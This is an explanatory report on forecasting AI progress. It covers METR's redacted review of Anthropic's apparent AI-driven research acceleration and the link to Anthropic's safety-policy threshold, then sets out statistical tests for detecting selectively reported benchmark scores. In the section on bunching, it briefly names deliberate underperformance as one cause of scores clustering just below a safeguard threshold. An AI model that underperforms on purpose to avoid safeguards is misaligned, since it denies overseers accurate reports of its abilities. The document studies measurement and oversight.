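That range makes a large difference to a forecast. The recent trend line in METR's graph rises by 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. At 1.3 times that pace, Anthropic would gain about 20 points over the next year, and at 3 times it would gain about 45.

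METR gave several reasons why it could be wrong in either direction, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces them in German translation. The acceleration could be smaller than it looks, because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check and Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be larger, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than models' effects in the real world.

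### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR says its estimate of AI's share is substantially uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

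Outsiders can see only part of the evidence for the 80% figure. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI let them try many more ideas, but one said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. 80,000 Hours cites the timing as evidence, since the acceleration began around when Claude could first write code on its own for hours. The timing is weak evidence about the cause, because a better training method could have both improved Claude's coding and made its benchmark scores rise faster.

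*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of short posts that was still growing in November 2026, gives one version of that explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

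The cause of Anthropic's speedup affects what a forecaster should expect next. After OpenAI's speedup, its scores rose along a roughly straight line at the new pace. If Anthropic's speedup has the same cause, its scores should do the same. If AI's help is the main cause instead, each better model could speed up work on the next, and progress could keep accelerating.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details, so a forecaster can't tell how close any of these limits might be.

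### Why did the public trend stay steady?

Epoch AI's series for the best model from any developer shows no break in late 2025. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the series had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to nostalgebraist, the slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 and has been roughly constant since.

The main reason for the difference is probably that METR studied one company, while Epoch AI's series follows whichever company is ahead. In the public ECI data, nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's own trend steepened by a factor of about 2 in late 2025. OpenAI had led for much of the time since its own speedup, so Anthropic could accelerate for a while without changing the industry's trend. A hypothetical example shows how this works:

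| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 160 |
| Developer B | 95 | 105 | 125 | 145 | 165 |
| Best model from either | 100 | 115 | 130 | 145 | 165 |

Developer B doubles its pace after year 1, from 10 points a year to 20. The best score keeps rising by 15 points a year until B catches up in year 3, and then rises by 20. If Anthropic has now taken the lead, as nostalgebraist believes, and keeps up its recent pace, Epoch AI's series should also steepen. Public results over the next year could therefore test METR's conclusion, as long as Anthropic doesn't start holding its models back for longer.

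The starting points of the two comparisons also differ. METR compared Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025. Epoch AI's industry series had already sped up in 2024, so its growth just before October 2025 was faster to begin with. A forecaster who compared the latest industry trend with the one before 2024 would also find a doubling. (Moving the breakpoint can change such estimates a good deal.)

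Comparing Anthropic with its own past may also exaggerate the speedup. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of the acceleration isn't real, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question using public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

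### Did progress speed up or jump once?

thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the acceleration shows up only when internal models are counted. This is too strong if nostalgebraist is right about the public ECI data, though those data are sparse and noisy. The unreleased models matter more for deciding whether Anthropic's progress sped up for good or made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

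Three of these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The newer models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which makes it much less plausible that Mythos was a single step up with no other change in pace. With only the public models, thezvi argues, one could still describe it that way.

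A jump could still explain part of the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for this, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. These are informal fits to a handful of models, but assuming a jump noticeably changes the forecast. If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, a gain of 29 points in the past year could mean a lasting pace of 29 points, or a jump of 8 points plus a lasting pace of 21. The forecast for the next year would then be 29 points or 21.

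Data on training compute would help settle this. METR found that compute growth did not accelerate, but this may not contradict Ord, because METR was describing overall growth and he was describing one unusually large run. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, written before METR's review, Forecasting AI Futures examined the Mythos jump but could not find reliable compute estimates for Anthropic's recent models. METR had compute figures but could not publish the details.

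### Different benchmarks and different dates

The AECI and the ECI also contain different benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's review, Todd writes that he could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess was that Anthropic's index has more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch AI's high-end scores more. Forecasting AI Futures adds that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks.

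Either could inflate the 1.9, but neither explains why Anthropic's late-2025 break also appears in the ordinary ECI. If Anthropic published its models' scores on each benchmark in the AECI, others could see how much of the acceleration comes from a few benchmarks.

METR dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees. Using release dates for older models and internal dates for the newest would make recent progress look too fast, because the newest models would appear earlier on the graph than if they were also plotted by release date.

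Dating every model by its release has the opposite problem if delays are getting longer, because it understates acceleration. If the time between internal use and release grows by three months over a year, 12 months of internal progress are spread over 15 months of public releases, and a true acceleration of 1.9 looks like 1.5. To hide the acceleration completely, the delay would have to grow by almost 11 months in one year. Growing delays are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between METR's result and the public trend.

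### The August risk report

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains in its models' abilities.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

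The public statement was compatible with 1.97, but also with 1.2. Starting from the earlier pace of 15 points a year, a forecaster who assumed 1.5 would have expected about 7 points less progress over a year than one who knew the private figure. According to the news site KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This criticism seems fair, since Anthropic could have written "roughly twice" without revealing anything about its methods.

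The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that the threshold is crossed when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its review or see the unredacted text, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

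Anthropic soon changed its position. On 2 November, it warned in its filings for a stock market listing that it might be close to the threshold. By 10 November, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. Anthropic based the change partly on what it expects from its next models, so this isn't independent confirmation that progress has doubled.

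### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would disclose commercially sensitive information and give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report within weeks on how fast Anthropic is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy.

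His argument is strong for details of training methods but weaker for summary figures, because a competitor learns much less from a growth rate about how to achieve it. OpenAI has published its agents' success rates on internal research tasks, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. Still, competitors could learn even from a summary which areas are worth investing in, and outsiders can't judge how often this applies without seeing what Anthropic removed.

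Anthropic did not choose the redactions at random, so the remaining evidence may be misleading. If Anthropic mostly removed methods that work, the missing evidence should favour a large acceleration. 80,000 Hours reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. It is less clear which way the missing evidence points for future progress, because Anthropic also removed details of the bottlenecks that could slow it.

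### What can readers check?

Redactions don't always matter this much. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, further details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report. METR's Sato listed these omissions publicly and said none of them affected the conclusions.

A document can also depend on hidden evidence without containing any redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR found no redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on, but the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

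Readers of the November review can compare Anthropic's public models with those of other developers, try other trend lines on the AECI graph, as dprkay did, and consider METR's interests and past work. They can't check whether the redacted evidence supports a doubling, how METR arrived at 80%, or whether Anthropic gave METR a representative set of data. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

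Readers can still learn from a conclusion they can't check, depending on how likely METR would be to reach it if it were false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. If METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, the forecaster should raise that estimate to 63% after METR reports one.

Counting the AECI result as further evidence would then be a mistake, because METR had already used it to reach its conclusion. If the forecaster thought a figure of 1.9 was three times more likely with a real doubling than without one, counting it separately would raise the chance to 84%. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. Without the redacted evidence,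 a forecaster can't work out how much of METR's conclusion is independent of the AECI.

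## How can selective measurement be detected?

Forecasters can't see withheld results, but they can sometimes show that results are missing. The most reliable way is to compare the published results with a complete list of the studies that researchers began. Medicine has such a list for new drugs because companies must register a trial with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use it to get a drug approved. They state in advance how they will analyse the trial, and later submit the results with the raw data.

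*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's list of trials for 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive (51%), but 48 of the 51 trials in the journals looked positive (94%).

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
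|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Missing trials explain only about half of the difference. If the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive. The rise from 73% to 94% came from the 11 trials that the journals presented as positive but the FDA did not. Each of those articles highlighted a favourable result instead of the main outcome that the company had named in advance, and nine omitted the main outcome. A list of trials would have shown that 23 were missing, but not that the journals had presented these 11 differently.

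The published effect was 32% larger than the effect across all 74 trials. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit negative results or journals had rejected them. Even a complete list of trials can therefore show that results were published selectively without showing who was responsible.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) followed up on four newer antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. They found that journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from about a tenth for the older drugs, and that the inflation of the average effect had halved. New rules on registering trials and reporting their results probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, which may have made them harder to leave unpublished.

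### What a list of AI tests would contain

For an AI test, the evaluator would enter these details before starting:

- the exact version of the model
- the benchmark, and which of its questions the model will get
- the scaffold, prompts and settings
- the limit on tokens or money, and the number of runs
- the one score that will count as the main result

Afterwards, the evaluator would add the score or the reason for stopping early. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials of an AI system and publishes only the one with a positive result. A reader with the list would see three entries and one publication.

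The list would also need a rule about which tests to include. Developers test many unfinished versions of a model during training, and if the list included all of those tests, most of its scores would be unpublished for innocent reasons. Listing only tests of versions that the developer considered releasing would be more useful. Developers could also evade such a list more easily than drug companies can evade the FDA's, because a drug trial needs clinics and patients, while an engineer can run a benchmark in an afternoon without telling anyone. The testing software would therefore have to record every run automatically.

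No public list of this kind appears to exist for frontier models. Singh and colleagues could count private variants on the Arena only by prompting anonymous models to identify themselves. Forecasters therefore usually have to look for signs of selection in the published results. Statisticians have devised many tests for this, but in 2008 Turner and colleagues knew of none that could reliably detect bias or rule it out.

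### Funnel plots and Egger's test

A funnel plot shows each study's result against its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Without selection, the imprecise studies scatter widely around the average and the precise ones lie close to it, so the points form a symmetrical funnel. If researchers publish only statistically significant improvements, an imprecise study is published only when its measured improvement happens to be large, so part of one side of the funnel is missing.

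Suppose again that a new way of prompting really adds 1 point to a model's score, and teams publish only statistically significant gains.

| Standard error of the study | Share of studies published | Average published gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 98% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 points | 52% | 1.4 |
| 1 point | 17% | 2.5 |
| 2 points | 7% | 4.8 |

Egger's test, named after the first author of *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test* (1997), puts a number on this asymmetry. It fits the line

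**gain / standard error = a + b × (1 / standard error)**

Without selection, the left-hand side is the true gain multiplied by the study's precision, plus noise, so a should be close to zero. For the four averages in the table, a is about 2.

The 1997 paper tried the test on eight medical questions where the combined result of smaller trials could be compared with the result of a large one. It found asymmetry in three of the four cases where the two disagreed, and in none of the four where they agreed. This is encouraging, but eight cases is a very small sample.

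A funnel plot can also be asymmetric for reasons other than selective reporting. Small studies may use weaker methods or test a treatment on the people who benefit most. In *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, Sterne, Sutton and colleagues advise against testing for asymmetry when there are fewer than about ten studies or when all the standard errors are similar.

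The test can also miss selection that certainly happened. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud (2012) drew funnel plots of the published trials in the 2008 antidepressant study and saw no asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs. Each drug had only about four published trials on average. A model that pooled all the drugs suggested that smaller trials had larger effects, but its 95% interval included zero.

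Funnel plots work poorly for AI benchmarks because every developer uses the same questions, so the standard errors hardly differ. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a model that scores 60% and 2.1 points for one that scores 90%. The better model has a smaller error only because its score is closer to 100%, which can make the plot lopsided even without selection. Human-uplift trials vary more in size, but there are too few comparable trials for a funnel plot.

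*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of more than 2,000 reports on AI systems, could not use funnel plots because it recorded only whether results got better or worse, not by how much. Instead, it compared how often preprints reported an improvement with how often papers from named journals or conferences did, after adjusting for scale and year. If journal and conference papers reported improvements more often, that could mean that reviewers prefer positive results or that stronger teams submit there. The comparison can't detect studies that nobody wrote up.

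### P-curves

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In *P-Curve*, Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons proposed examining how significant p-values are distributed below 0.05.

If there is no effect, as many p-values should fall between 0.04 and 0.05 as below 0.01. If there is an effect, low values should be more common. For example, in studies with a 46% chance of detecting their effect, about six p-values fall below 0.01 for every one between 0.04 and 0.05. P-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is significant, tends to produce p-values just below 0.05.

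To run the test, an analyst divides each p-value by 0.05 and combines the results. Three studies with p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04 give 0.02, 0.04 and 0.8. Adding their natural logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives 14.7. If none of the studies had a real effect, a value at least this high would occur about 2% of the time. Selective reporting alone is therefore unlikely to explain these results, if the studies are independent.

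Other statisticians dispute these conclusions. *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool* notes that, under some conditions, low p-values can be more common even without a real effect. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using the tests at all. They show that the tests depend on a sum of transformed p-values and not on the shape of the curve, so curves with very different shapes can give the same result.

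Even a sound p-curve test would be little help with most AI forecasts, because it only tests whether a set of results contains any real effect, and few people doubt that newer models are better than older ones. Forecasters want to know how much the published results exaggerate the improvement. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) proves that the distribution of published test statistics can't put an upper limit on that exaggeration. If researchers publish only when their results suggest a large true effect, the published record can look exactly like honest reporting from a field where effects really are larger.

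Evidence of p-hacking doesn't show how large the total error is either. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) finds that p-hacking can add to the bias from selective publication or partly offset it.

### Scores just above a rival's

Bunching, an unusual number of results just on the favourable side of a threshold, can be a sign of selective measurement. For AI, the threshold could be a rival model's score. An analyst can collect many published comparisons, keep those in which the developer's model and its rival are within a point of each other, and count how often the developer's model is ahead. If developers published every close result, narrow wins and narrow losses should be about equally common. If each were equally likely, 16 or more wins in 20 close comparisons would occur about 0.6% of the time.

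The test assumes that true differences vary smoothly around zero. A developer can innocently break this assumption by improving a model until it beats the rival and only then releasing it. Small benchmarks also cause problems. Each question on GPQA Diamond is worth half a point, so only a few scores are possible within a point of the rival's.

A cluster of scores just below a limit would also be suspicious if exceeding that limit would oblige the developer to add safeguards. However, either withheld high scores or deliberate underperformance could produce such a cluster.

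The test can miss selection that has no sharp threshold. If every developer published the best of ten runs, all the scores would rise, but they would not necessarily bunch around any value.

### Too many successes

An analyst can also check whether a developer's model wins more often than expected. Suppose a launch table has 20 independent comparisons, each with a 50% chance of favouring the developer. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of wins and losses, 190 have exactly 18 wins, 20 have 19 and one has 20. The chance of 18 or more wins is therefore 211 / 1,048,576, or about 0.0002.

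In medicine, researchers can use the studies themselves to calculate how many significant results to expect. *Evaluation of Excess Significance Bias in Animal Studies of Neurological Diseases* adds up the power of each study (its chance of a significant result) to get the expected number, then compares it with the number observed. Unlike funnel plots, this test doesn't assume that selection depends on sample size. Its main weakness, though, is that power depends on the true effect, which nobody knows.

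A rough version of this test detects the selection that the antidepressant funnel plots missed. The published trials had a median of 153 patients and an average effect of 0.41 standard deviations. A trial of that size with two equal groups would have about a 72% chance of a significant result, so about 37 of the 51 should have been positive. The chance of getting 48 or more is below 0.0001. The same calculation for the FDA's complete list, with its smaller average effect of 0.31, predicts about 35 positive trials out of 74, and the FDA found 38. (This treats every trial as having the median size, so it is only approximate.)

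Independence between benchmark results is the hardest assumption to defend for AI launch tables, because a model that beats its rival on one coding benchmark will probably beat it on the next. The table shows how quickly 18 wins out of 20 stop being surprising as the correlation between results increases.

| Assumption about the 20 comparisons | Chance of 18 or more wins |
|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 50% chance | 0.02% |
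| Ten pairs, with the same winner within each pair | 1.1% |
| Four groups of five, with the same winner within each group | 6.3% |
| Independent, but the model's win rate could equally be anything from 0% to 100% | 14% |
| Independent, each with a 90% chance | 68% |

The last two rows show that a strong model and selective reporting can produce the same table. To tell them apart, an analyst needs an outside estimate of how often the model should win. If independent evaluators had found that the model beat its rival on 60% of a broad set of benchmarks, the chance of 18 or more wins would be about 0.4%, assuming the comparisons were independent. Even then, the developer could have had a fair reason for its choice of benchmarks, such as choosing mostly coding benchmarks because it built the model for coding.

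Researchers in other fields have long used p-curves, bunching tests and excess-success tests, but nobody appears to have published an application of them to AI developers' benchmark tables, so forecasters should treat them as untried here.

### Re-running a developer's scores

Reported results are easier to check in AI than in medicine, because an outsider can often repeat a test within days. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs. This is good evidence against inflated scores on that benchmark, but repeating a test can't show whether the developer left out other benchmarks.

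Mismatched scores may have a cause other than selection. The scaffold has the largest effect on agentic benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The company MiniMax reported that its model's score on another benchmark differed by 23 points depending on which programming interface connected the test to the model.

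For models that anyone can download, scores also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short or refused requests when busy, and such errors were more common with newer models. A re-run soon after release may therefore produce a score that is too low, even if the developer reported its own scores honestly.

Two scores on the same benchmark may also be based on different questions. When OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of technical issues. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be between 67% and 71%. Differences of that size can arise without selective reporting.

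Re-running one benchmark is rarely enough to detect a developer that publishes its best run. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, publishing the best of ten runs adds about 3 points on average. An outsider who averages eight runs will measure the true score well, but a developer that ran the benchmark only once could also have scored 3 points too high by luck. If the developer publishes the best of ten runs on each of ten benchmarks, the average excess of 3 points is more than four times its standard error, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

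Outsiders can also run a test under many reasonable settings and check where the published score falls. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses AI agents to run a similar check on published empirical research. In one paper it checked, only the published choice of sample, out of several variants, gave a significant result. According to the study, such patterns don't prove selective reporting or show what the researchers intended.

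Comparing a published benchmark score with scores from other settings requires enough runs to separate the effect of the settings from chance. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. A published score of 80% would be at the top of that range, but this would not be evidence that the settings were chosen to raise it.

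### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems developed by Epoch AI. When Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The gap looks like a clear case of selective reporting, but several other things had changed:

- OpenAI's figure came from a run with an unusually large amount of computation per problem.
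- The released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December, tuned for everyday use.
- OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold than Epoch AI did.
- Epoch AI used 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180.

If the larger set included all of the earlier problems, the change in problems can't explain the whole gap, and the model version, the computation or the scaffold must have made a difference. Solving 25% of 180 problems means solving 45. Even if the same model under the same conditions had failed all 110 added problems, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, which is about three standard errors above Epoch AI's result.

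An evaluator would separate these causes by changing one at a time. If the December version also scored about 10% with ordinary computation, the extra computation would account for most of the gap. If the released version scored about 25% with the extra computation, the change of version would account for little of it. Outsiders couldn't run the December version, so they couldn't complete the comparison.

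OpenAI was still selective in what it emphasised. Its announcement stressed the higher score, although its December chart also showed a lower one, close to what Epoch AI later measured. A forecaster could reasonably use 25% as an estimate of what OpenAI could achieve at high cost, but not of what customers would get from the released model.

### Testing what developers left out

Outsiders can check published scores by re-running the benchmarks. To detect withheld scores, they have to run the benchmarks that a developer omitted and see whether the model does worse than expected from its overall ability, as measured, for instance, by its ECI. A low raw score isn't enough evidence, because the benchmark may simply be hard.

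With enough models and benchmarks, the analyst can fit a regression:

**log odds that the developer reported the score = a + b × (later score − expected score) + other factors**

The other factors would include the benchmark's cost and age, whether models already score close to its maximum, and which developer released the model. A positive b means developers report a benchmark more often when their model does well on it. For tests of dangerous skills, developers might instead withhold high scores, which would make b negative.

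Suppose outsiders later run 100 combinations of models and benchmarks under the same conditions.

| Later score | Reported by the developer | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Above expectation | 48 | 12 |
| Below expectation | 20 | 20 |

The odds of reporting are 4 to 1 for the better scores and even for the others, so the odds ratio is 4. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 9.7. This would be good evidence of selection if the other factors didn't explain the pattern and the comparisons were independent, but it leaves the strength of the selection very uncertain.

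The outsiders must use their own scores for the reported benchmarks as well as the omitted ones. Developers usually know how to get the best performance from their own models, so if the analyst compared developers' scores on the reported benchmarks with outsiders' scores on the rest, the omitted benchmarks would look worse even if the developer had chosen which ones to omit at random.

The choice of what to re-test can introduce a new bias. If outsiders run only the omitted benchmarks where they already suspect a low score, they will find selection almost everywhere. Noise in the later scores makes real selection look weaker. Delay also causes errors, because the developer may have updated or withdrawn the model.

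This kind of regression works in medicine when a complete list supplies the missing outcomes. In the 2022 antidepressant study, Turner and colleagues used it to estimate how much a trial's outcome affected the odds of accurate publication. For the newer drugs, journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. Ordinary logistic regression fails when one group has a rate of 100%, so they used a version designed for such cases and got an odds ratio of 35, with an interval from 1.8 to 693. AI analysts with only 30 results would face similar uncertainty.

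The closest published test for selective measurement in AI appears to be in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), which examined 1,122 cases in which researchers proposed AI as a replacement for an existing method. The paper tested whether researchers were more likely to report computing costs when the AI method performed better, and found no sign of this (p = 0.81). But the test concerned missing costs, not missing performance scores, and could include only published results. Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on benchmark scores that AI developers left out.

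## Can estimates be corrected for missing results?

An analyst has to record a result as missing before correcting for it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that 15 participants had put the chance below 50% and one had never directly answered. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

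This error was small, since at most 1 of 16 participants (6%) could have believed that the model met the threshold. Other problems with the survey could matter more. Anthropic followed up only with the five participants who had first chosen a higher answer, so the follow-up could only lower the result. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it received only summaries of the conversations. The lowest available answer was "below 50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, their average estimate could have been anything from 0% to almost 50%. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating research during months of public use.

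### How the ECI handles an empty cell

In Ho and colleagues' benchmark data, four fifths of the scores are missing. The ECI gets around this with a formula like the one CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, but for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model is expected to score 50% when the two are equal. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 ECI points for its score on WeirdML to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same increase on ARC-AGI.

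Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores that exist. In this hypothetical example, all three benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy (D = 130) | Medium (D = 140) | Hard (D = 150) | Plain average | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 50% | 27% | 50% | 140 |
| Model B | not tested | 62% | 38% | 50% | 145 |

The plain averages are equal only because evaluators didn't test model B on the easy benchmark. Both of B's scores imply a capability of 145, so the formula predicts that B would have scored 82% on the easy benchmark, which would raise its average to 61%. This correction works even if evaluators skipped the benchmark because B was obviously too strong for it, since B's other scores already show how strong it is. Statisticians would call the skipped score missing at random.

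Real models don't fit the formula exactly. Suppose model C scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 73% on the medium one, both of which imply a capability of 150. It scores only 18% on the hard one, which implies 135. Averaging the three gives 145. If the developer withholds the 18%, the estimate rises to 150, and the formula predicts a score of 50% on the hard benchmark. At 14 points a year, the extra 5 points equal about four months of progress.

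If the hard score were missing for an unrelated reason, model C would still look 5 points too strong. But other models would be missing scores that were better than expected, and the errors would tend to cancel out across models. They don't cancel out when developers mostly withhold low scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for each model doesn't account for this, because it is calculated from the scores alone.

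According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this bias, because those results appear whatever the outcome. If Epoch AI ran the hard benchmark on model C, the estimate would return to 145. This protection may be weaker for older models, because Epoch AI took the scores on some older benchmarks from developers' reports. If developers reported selectively, the older models look too strong and progress since then looks too slow.

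A model's score can also be wrong when no one has withheld results. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An evaluator who ran mostly coding tests would therefore overrate Claude models.

### What the robustness checks can detect

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then changed parts of the method to see whether the result held:

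- They removed benchmarks at random 100 times. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.
- They changed which benchmark fixed the scale, and the capability estimates moved very little.
- They replaced the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It predicted held-out scores about equally well.
- They lowered the number of benchmarks a model needed. Most estimates stayed similar, but more models got implausible ones.
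- They added the sparse data from before 2023, which lowered the estimate to 0.42 units a year.

The trend therefore doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. But removing benchmarks at random only shows how random gaps would affect the trend, so it can't reveal bias from scores that developers withheld on purpose.

Ho and colleagues tested for selective reporting by comparing nine recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported results on to ten that none had. Models looked 0.12 units stronger on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which benchmark they used to set the scale.

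This is mildly reassuring, but the test isn't very sensitive. The average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard error of roughly 0.1 or more, so a true difference of 0.3 units, about half a year of progress, would also be compatible with the data. The test also treats a benchmark as reported if any of the developers published a score on it for any model, so it would miss a developer that published its score for one model and withheld it for the next.

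### Filling in the missing scores

Another approach is to predict each missing score from the known scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per model, instead of the ECI's one, explained over 90% of the differences between models on the benchmarks those models shared. When they hid some of the known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. It was 4.83 points for new models when the method had only five known scores per model and was trained on data from before their release.

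They hid only published scores. If developers withhold results that are 15 points lower than expected from the models' other scores, the method could predict published scores well and still overestimate the withheld ones by about 15 points. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tests another prediction method on the same table, notes that there is no ground truth for entries that were originally missing.

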